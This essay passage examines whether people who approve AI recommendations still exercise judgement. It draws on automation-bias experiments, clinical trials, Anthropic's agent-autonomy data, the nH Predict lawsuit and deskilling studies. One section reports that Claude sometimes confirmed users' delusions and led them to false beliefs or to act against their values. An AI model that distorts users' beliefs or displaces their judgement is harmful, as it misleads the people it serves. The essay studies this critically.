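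Zillow bore nearly all the loss from its algorithm's errors because it owned the overpriced houses. One algorithm was misjudging one market, so the errors came together, and the company looked successful until many purchases went wrong at once. Competition corrected the mistake, as it did with self-driving cars, because the damage was large, quick to appear and easy to trace. If Zillow had only sold its price estimates to other buyers, they would have owned the houses, and Zillow would have had much less reason to stop.

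## Whether a person who approves an AI's choice still decides

A firm can keep human review and still get little human judgement from it. The amount depends on what the software shows the reviewer, how long she has to look at it, and what consequences she faces for refusing.

### A recruiter with a shortlist

Suppose a recruiter has to fill one post from 400 applications. Her software ranks them, shows her the top five with a short summary of each, and recommends one. She decides whom to interview and signs the offer, so she has formal authority over the appointment. In the World Economic Forum article, Bader describes a recruiter in a similar position and argues that much of the choice has been made before she clicks.

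The ranking probably matters most. By the time she opens the file, the software has set aside 395 people, and she can't choose someone she has never heard of. Suppose eight of those 395 are better than anyone on the list. If she reads 20 of the rejected applications at random, she has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of the eight.

The recruiter also relies on the summaries for what she knows about the other five. Park writes that managers want AI partly because it condenses long material, and notes that this shapes what information reaches them. If a summary mentions a two-year gap in someone's career but omits that he was caring for his mother, the recruiter may reason well and still reject the wrong person.

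The recommended candidate is the default, since accepting the recommendation takes one click, while choosing someone else may mean writing a justification. Bader thinks oversight becomes ceremonial when managers have to defend every departure from the system. The recruiter also has a personal reason to accept the recommendation, because she is easier to blame for a bad hire if she overruled the procedure than if she followed it.

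Finally, software that produces shortlists in seconds can set a pace that leaves no time to check them. A recruiter who has to get through 40 shortlists in a seven-hour day has about ten minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read five full applications, let alone any of the rejected ones.

She could ask the software to think again, but this may not help. Park models an AI that chooses between two options and normally picks one of them with probability *p*. To make it favour the other, the user's instructions have to move it away from its normal behaviour by at least

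½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))).

This distance is 0.51 if the AI picks its usual option 90 per cent of the time, 1.61 at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent. The vendor's training limits how far any instruction can move the AI. A recruiter whose software nearly always favours unbroken careers may therefore be unable to change that preference with instructions, however good her reasons are.

All of this can happen even if the recruiter is hardworking and well trained. She might still overrule the software often if she notices when it is wrong, and researchers have tested whether people notice such errors.

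### Experiments with wrong answers

Researchers usually study this by giving people an AI that is deliberately wrong some of the time. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot. Without telling them, Shaw and Nave had set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way.

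In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person delegates one step but stays in charge of the reasoning.

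The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot changed anyone's mind, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. A better measure of the chatbot's influence is the accuracy of participants who had access to it, which was 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. The experiment randomised who had the chatbot and when it erred, so the chatbot caused these differences. Access to it also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half its answers were wrong. That is a bad sign for human review, because a confident approver has less reason to check the AI's answer.

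An approver also has to recognise when she doesn't know enough to approve. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this with 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The AI's advice was almost always wrong. In some versions, participants earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing.

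| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and people deferred to it just as much as when they had asked for it. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, access to AI cut the rate of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100.

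The participants may have had good reasons to defer to the AI, even though its advice was usually wrong. They did not know that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong, and they may well have had good experiences with other chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the wrong advice rules out explaining the deference as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The experiments do show that when an answer is available, people almost stop saying that they don't know.

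People seem to learn to distrust a bad adviser only if they find out that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 hard questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record, and the fifth measured its influence. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so being consistently wrong did not make the assistant less persuasive.

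Jones and colleagues also found that people trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83 per cent to 65 per cent in their last experiment. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and people who enjoy thinking hard about problems were the most resistant.

Much real-world review resembles the version without feedback. The recruiter will see how the person she hired performs, but never how the other 399 candidates would have done.

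### Doctors and planted errors

Puzzles and film trivia are a poor test of professionals, who know more about their subject and have more to lose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

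The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice also made doctors about 18 percentage points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. According to NEJM Clinician, roughly 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the harm done by errors and can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

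Wrong AI suggestions mislead even very experienced readers, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with about 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more training strongly protected against automation bias, though the sample is too small to establish the size of the effect.

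These trials show that wrong advice makes doctors perform worse, but they can't show how often this happens in hospitals, because a real product that was wrong in 30 or 50 per cent of cases would not last long. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each might be harder to catch, since a doctor who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

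Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some doctors received help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of doctors without PreA, and the researchers found no significant difference in how the two groups recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. It is good evidence that the chatbot did not noticeably distort their decisions, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, whether or not they still thought about it.

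### Good advice that people ignore

People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring an AI's good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though the model scored higher working alone. The doctors must have left a lot of good advice unused. GPT-4 is now far out of date, but the result is still a reason not to simply tell people to be more sceptical. Doctors need to tell the model's correct answers from its errors, because trusting it less would have led them to catch more of its errors but ignore even more of its correct answers.

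Some designs improve this ability. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. But they got only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had to work alone. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. Feedback probably accounts for most of the improvement, since money alone had little effect in the film experiments and feedback alone had a large effect in those by Jones and colleagues.

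A firm that gets no natural feedback could plant known errors among the cases its reviewers see and tell the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would take staff time, and managers would have to accept evidence that their review process was failing.

The form of the advice also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a randomised experiment with radiologists in which step-by-step explanations improved accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made people more likely to follow wrong advice. This is a little surprising, since a list of alternatives seems more likely to make people think for themselves.

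Warnings can also help. In the trial described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and a traffic-light signal showing how likely each recommendation was to be right. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

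The average rating from three other language models set the colour of the light, so the doctors became better reviewers partly by leaving some of the reviewing to these models. This fails when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, because the light is then green and the doctor is less likely to check.

### What agents' users approve

Programmers who use AI agents make approval decisions all day, and vendors can observe these decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve every action. Users can instead let it approve its own actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent.

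Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people check each step in advance at first but, as they gain experience, switch to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This resembles the control that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, which does not depend on approving every action.

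The figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Users who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up were unusually keen, and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Interruptions are also weak evidence of judgement. Of those Anthropic examined, 32 per cent supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5 per cent happened because the user changed what they wanted.

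Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which gave users more chances to decide. But Claude determines when those chances arise, and it can't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches it had drawn up itself, which puts the programmer in much the same position as the recruiter with her five candidates.

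Little was at stake in most of this work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions were irreversible and that nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where a user can often test the result. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, so the mix of work may have changed since.

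*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93 per cent approval rate for agents' requests for permission. The rate alone can't show whether users considered the requests before approving them. To find out, a vendor would need to know how long people looked at each request, or how many harmful requests they approved in a test.

### When people overrule an algorithm

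Overrides are better evidence than approvals that a person is still deciding, but they don't show that she is deciding well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when setting bail. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the economists had to estimate it, and the judges could not easily learn from their mistakes.

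*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with staff who left sooner.

Caseworkers at a child-abuse hotline did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines decisions made while a fault caused the hotline's software to display wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family, while the recruiter may have nothing to compare with her AI summaries.

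All three studies concern algorithms much simpler than today's AI, and better systems are harder to override usefully. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 95 per cent of the time, and a reviewer spots 60 per cent of its errors. Her overrides correct more mistakes than they cause only if she wrongly rejects fewer than about 3 in 100 of its correct decisions. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 6 in 1,000. An employer that counts mistakes would therefore have good reason to discourage overrides as its system improves. The bail judges had real authority over bail, but using their discretion made their decisions less accurate. They would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation, but they would then have had almost no authority.

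### The nH Predict case

The best-known accusation that human review is only a formality is against the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued the company and its subsidiary naviHealth over a program called nH Predict. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private company provides the public health insurance that older Americans receive. The plaintiffs allege that the defendants used the program in place of doctors to deny care in nursing facilities after a hospital stay.

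UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps patients and care teams plan for future needs. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who reviews the patient's records and decides.

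According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported evidence of pressure on staff in internal documents, which showed that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to every patient, it would have left staff almost no room for judgement, but if it applied to an average, they could have departed from individual projections as long as the differences cancelled out.

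The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided who is right. It dismissed several claims but let two contract claims continue, because UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) explicitly leaves for later whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The order requires the company to hand over documents on how it developed and used the program, and on the pay and discipline of the staff who make care recommendations, but not the source code.

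The order also cites a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding gives the plaintiffs only limited support because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and software at the same time. Stricter human reviewers, the software, or both could have caused the increase.

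The two sides' accounts are also partly compatible. A doctor may have read the patient's records before signing every denial, while the projected discharge date determined which cases reached a doctor and when. The doctor would then have decided each case, but the program would have had much of the control over who was at risk of losing care. To establish whether this happened, the court would need to know how closely denials followed the projected dates, how often the medical directors departed from them, and what happened to staff who did.

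In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about December 2027. On 1 September, the court let the defendants amend their answer, gave the plaintiffs more time to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the other deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The case may therefore reach trial later than planned. A trial would settle whether UnitedHealth broke a promise to its customers, which is a narrower question than whether its doctors exercised judgement.

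### Whether deference is itself good judgement

A person who follows an adviser better than herself is still thinking, and may be thinking very well. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of Shaw and Nave's work, accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. Shaw and Nave's results support this. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people who had a chatbot got about 51 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent for people without one. If people had used the chatbot the same way whatever its accuracy, it would have improved their scores as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time.

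The records on bail and hiring support this reply too. It is a good answer to anyone who measures the value of human review by how often reviewers disagree with the machine. But it justifies the results, and anyone who gives it accepts that the person who approves may no longer be the one who decides. Suppose a hospital compares a program with its own radiologists on thousands of scans, finds the program better, and tells the radiologists to accept its reading of routine cases. The hospital's managers exercised judgement, and probably good judgement, when they made the rule. The radiologist who signs the next scan adds very little to that decision, although she may be the one who has to answer for it.

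Someone also has to notice when such a rule stops being right. If the vendor replaces the program with a worse version and every radiologist accepts its readings as instructed, the hospital could take a long time to find out. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the radiologists would not notice from the advice alone. The hospital would need the safeguard the invented bank lacked, a sample of cases that people judge without seeing the program's answer.

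Nobody can say that the recruiter's software is more accurate than she is without first defining a good hire. Suppose the vendor trained it to predict which applicants will stay for at least a year. It may do this far better than she does, but she might prefer someone who would improve the whole department and leave after ten months. If her employer chose the one-year target knowing that it could exclude such people, she can defer to the software and still be carrying out a human decision. If the vendor chose the target and nobody at the firm has asked what it is, her approval doesn't make it the firm's decision.

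## Whether people lose the ability to judge for themselves

A recruiter who approves every shortlist her software produces might still choose well without it. After ten years of approving, she might not, and then her employer couldn't restore human judgement just by giving the decision back to her. AI could weaken that ability in three ways. An experienced doctor might get worse at a skill because she practises it less or pays less attention. A student might never learn a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Someone who has kept all her skills might stop trusting her own values or perceptions and, for example, ask a chatbot what to think of her husband.

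### Skills that fade

The main evidence that AI makes experienced people worse at their work comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use it to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-spotting software at the end of 2021. As part of a larger trial, the clinics used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

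All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Doctors with that much experience don't forget how to recognise a polyp in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI assistance become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and also blamed over-reliance. If they are right, the doctors lost a habit of attention, which might come back faster than a lost skill would.

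A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and an obvious one here is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were therefore busier and saw a different mix of patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors had spent looking. Detection rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which often happens when an unusually good run ends.

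Two other figures in the study make it less likely that deskilling is the whole explanation. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved earlier without it. Since AI raised detection by an average of about 8 percentage points in 20 randomised trials, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for preventing cancer, hardly changed, though these are too rare for the study to detect a modest decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

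Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

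| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The study could have missed a small loss, partly because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

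Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) fits this explanation less well. It analysed 4,712 patients at a centre that had AI in half of its examination units, and detection without AI did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors can improve for other reasons over such a long period, which could hide a loss.

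*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing rather than a demonstrated effect, which seems right. But these doctors all kept steering the instrument and watching the screen themselves. The invented bank's officers would stop assessing borrowers altogether for years, and none of the three studies tested anything like that.

### Skills that people never learn

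Researchers can test the effect of AI on learners more directly by randomly choosing who gets it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to PPC Land. The AI group didn't save much time. Engineer's Codex gives median times of about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

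The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing faults in code. Shen and Tamkin chose the skills in the quiz because people need them to supervise AI. A junior engineer who learns Trio this way may therefore finish her first project but be unable to tell whether the AI's code for the next one works.

The engineers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cautions that these groups were small. The engineers also chose their own approach, so those who delegated may have been less interested in learning Trio to begin with.

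*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a much larger trial, with about 1,000 secondary-school pupils, that had a similar result. Pupils who practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the class was doing well.

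Learners may also remember little of work that AI did for them. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who used AI with 26 who didn't. The AI users finished one task in about half the time. In a later test, 41 per cent of them could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the other group. Few programmers need to memorise their code, so forgetting it is weaker evidence than failing a debugging question, but it suggests that many of the AI users had barely read what they handed in.

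Other experiments found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though a gap of that size could more easily be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile.

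The main difference may be what learners do with the time AI saves. Contractor and Reyes held study time nearly constant, so their students could not use AI to finish early and leave, as they could outside a laboratory. If AI helps a student learn 20 per cent more per minute, but she stops after 40 minutes instead of an hour, she learns as much as she would have in 48 minutes without it, a fifth less than before. In a study of Chinese secondary pupils that Contractor and Reyes cite, the pupils whose exam scores suffered from AI were mostly those who rushed through their homework. Scores were no worse among pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as everyone else.

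It also matters whether the AI explains the work or does it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor, and in four of them those learners did better on later tests. In the mathematics trial, pupils using a version of GPT-4 that gave hints written by teachers scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those with the plain version. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three tools for learning competitive programming. Learners gained most from the one that withheld full solutions and had them run and debug their own code, though each group had fewer than 20 people.

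An AI tutor that withholds answers doesn't always help students learn more. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which students did a programming exercise with no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or a tutor that gave advice without revealing the solution. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the students without AI.

Pupils who used a plain chatbot in the mathematics trial ended up worse at working alone, while undergraduates who used one in Contractor and Reyes's experiment ended up better. The studies differed in the learners' ages, the subject and the test, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the opposite results. They do rule out any claim that AI helps or harms learning in general.

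The results for working professionals may matter more for human judgement. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps a senior lawyer learns from a good draft because she can see why it is good. If this pattern holds elsewhere, AI would widen the gap between people who already have judgement and those who still need to acquire it, even before firms stop hiring juniors, as Catalini and colleagues fear they will.

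AI can also train skills that are closer to judgement than programming is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured, a very large effect. The participants did the work themselves, whereas most employers buy AI to do the work for people.

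### Asking a chatbot what to think

People can also keep their skills but stop relying on them. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly persuade her that the land is scrub. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest when she otherwise would not. Or she might know what she thinks but, being short of time, send the council an AI-written comment that misstates her view. Disempowerment in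 this sense and loss of ability can each occur without the other.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest from none to severe. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's delusions, or the user left moral judgements or many decisions to Claude. More than 95 per cent of the ratings in a test set were within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of severe would meet it even if the human's rating was moderate.

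Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, there would be 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind daily.

A rate per conversation is a poor guide to how many people are affected. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who talked to Claude once a day would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one severe case in a year. But the risk was much higher when users were in crisis, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it, so most people probably have no severe cases and a few have many. The researchers could not check this because they examined each conversation separately.

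Moderate and severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, followed by society and culture, and health and wellness, at about 5 per cent each. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it, while others asked it whether to shower or eat first.

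The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying "it wasn't me". Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement in this sample, but they would have found one only if the user had recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation.

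In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that was not really their own, probably because these users often expressed regret. A vendor that trained its model to earn thumbs-ups could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. When the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score Claude's answers in training, it neither clearly rewarded nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

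Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, whether users had become more willing to confide in it, or whether different people were leaving ratings.

They see a possible link to society-wide loss of control. If people who work with AI outcompete people who work without it, but what they produce reflects the AI's values more than their own, important economic and cultural work could drift away from what people want even while people still do the jobs. They add that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes something more permanent and structural, which could happen with or without this kind of personal disempowerment. Their data support the first step of this argument only weakly, since the worst cases clustered in private life rather than at work. A manager who asks Claude whether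 her husband is manipulating her might still fully trust her own judgement about whom to promote.

### Skills that people gave up before

People have given up many skills to machines and been better off for it. *Who's in Charge?* does not count someone as disempowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Few people miss doing long division by hand. On this view, a programmer who can't write code without AI is no worse off than a driver who can't navigate by the stars, and she can use the time she saved on learning for something more useful.

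This is a good reply to the claim that every lost skill is a loss of control. It works for GPS because a driver can check the machine's answer with abilities she still has. She doesn't need astronomy to see that the road ends in a lake. A programmer who never learned to read or debug code often can't do the same. She can run the program and see whether it crashes, but she may not notice that it handles rare cases wrongly or exposes customers' data. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in the skill she would need to catch such errors.

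The reply fails in a similar way when the question is what someone values. Anyone can check a sum, but when a woman asks Claude about her marriage, only she can tell whether its advice fits what she wants from her life. If she no longer trusts her own sense of what she wants, she has nothing to compare the advice with, and another chatbot could only tell her whether the advice was typical.

Lost skills also matter when the machine may be unavailable. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that organisations often discover the value of human skill only when something breaks, because plausible AI output hides the loss until then. The paper offers no new data on this but cites a 2025 experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI and believed they had been faster. The tools in that experiment are long out of date, but programmers who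 misjudge their own speed by that much could also fail to notice that they are losing a skill.

Some loss of skill can be worth accepting. Suppose the whole drop in the Polish study was deskilling, so that doctors used to working with AI find adenomas in 22 per cent of patients when it is off, down from 28 per cent before they used it. If AI raises detection to 36 per cent, 8 points above the original rate, patients as a group gain as long as it is on for more than about 43 per cent of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have measured AI's benefit against doctors whom AI had already made worse. If the 8 points start from 22, doctors with AI reach only 30 per cent, and the software has to be on for more than three quarters of examinations for patients to gain. A hospital whose software rarely fails would exceed both thresholds.

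These averages apply only if doctors can carry on without the software, though somewhat less well. Even the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so they could return to their earlier way of working when the AI was removed. Doctors who had trained with the software from their first day would have no earlier way of working, and a hospital could not give them the skill to work without it by switching it off.

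## Whether law, liability and public resistance can stop or reverse the shift

A hospital whose doctors can still work without AI also needs a reason to let them do so. If competition doesn't provide one, a court, a regulator, an insurer or the public must. Courts and protesters have forced governments to take decisions back from software at least three times, but in each case the software followed a fairly simple formula. Laws that require human involvement have been less effective, partly because an organisation can often comply by adding a person's signature.

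### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on an exception must still offer safeguards. These may include the right to obtain human intervention, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

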